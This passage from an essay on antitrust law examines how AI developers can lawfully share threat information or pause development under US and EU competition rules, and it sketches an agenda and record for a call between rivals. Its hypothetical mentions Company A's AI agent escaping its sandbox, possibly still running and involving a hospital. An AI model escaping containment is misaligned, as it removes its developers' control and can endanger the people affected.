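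In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI developers that share threat information, according to Mills. Senators also sought to add an exemption to a defense bill, Gold reported that September (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. This objection is weaker against threat-sharing than against agreements to slow development, provided that small developers can take part.

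Felstead's cleanest solution for a pause is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses specified thresholds, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals.

### European competition law

Developers that sell in the European Union would also have to consider Article 101 of the EU's main treaty. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and expressly mentions limits on technical development. European courts presume that a company that hears a rival's confidential plans and stays in the market takes them into account. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A common AI safeguard should therefore be a minimum that any company may exceed. Article 101(3) can exempt an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers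 get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. The EU's regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, recognises that companies often make progress by combining complementary skills. However, it generally protects competitors automatically only up to a combined market share of 25 percent, which the leading developers could easily exceed.

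### A lawful agenda and record

Mondaq advises companies to define their collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information and keep their decisions independent. For the Saturday call about Company A's agent and the hospital, an agenda that follows this advice might be:

1. A lawyer states the purpose of the call and the subjects that are off limits.
2. Company A explains what its agent did, how it escaped and whether it is still running.
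3. A lists what the others should check immediately.
4. The others ask technical questions and offer help with containment.
5. The convener sets a time for the next call, and each company leaves to decide what to do.

Off-limits subjects would include prices, customers, launch dates, training schedules and computing budgets. Each company should send security engineers and a lawyer, and keep its product planners off the call. Sending the technical warning to developers outside the group as well would make it harder to argue that members were shutting out rivals.

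Small differences in wording matter. If A says "We have stopped these tests because our sandbox is faulty," it is reporting a decision it has already made and helping the others look for the fault. But anyone who says "We will stay stopped if you do" is inviting an agreement, and the lawyer should object immediately and record the objection.

The record should list who attended, when they met, what A disclosed, which files it sent and who received the warning. If the group made no joint decision, the record should say so, although this statement is worth little if everyone's behaviour contradicts it. A separate note from each company explaining its own decision would be better evidence. If B finds the same fault in its logs and suspends its tests, a dated note with the test results would show that B had a reason to stop that was independent of what A or C planned.

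Plaintiffs may be able to obtain any record of the companies' discussions. A full transcript might preserve a careless remark, while a list of names alone would leave a jury to guess what the companies discussed. A factual summary that the lawyers approve the same day is a reasonable compromise. If the engineers conclude that everyone should stop training, the convener should end that discussion and take the proposal to the Justice Department. No company should promise its rivals anything in the meantime.
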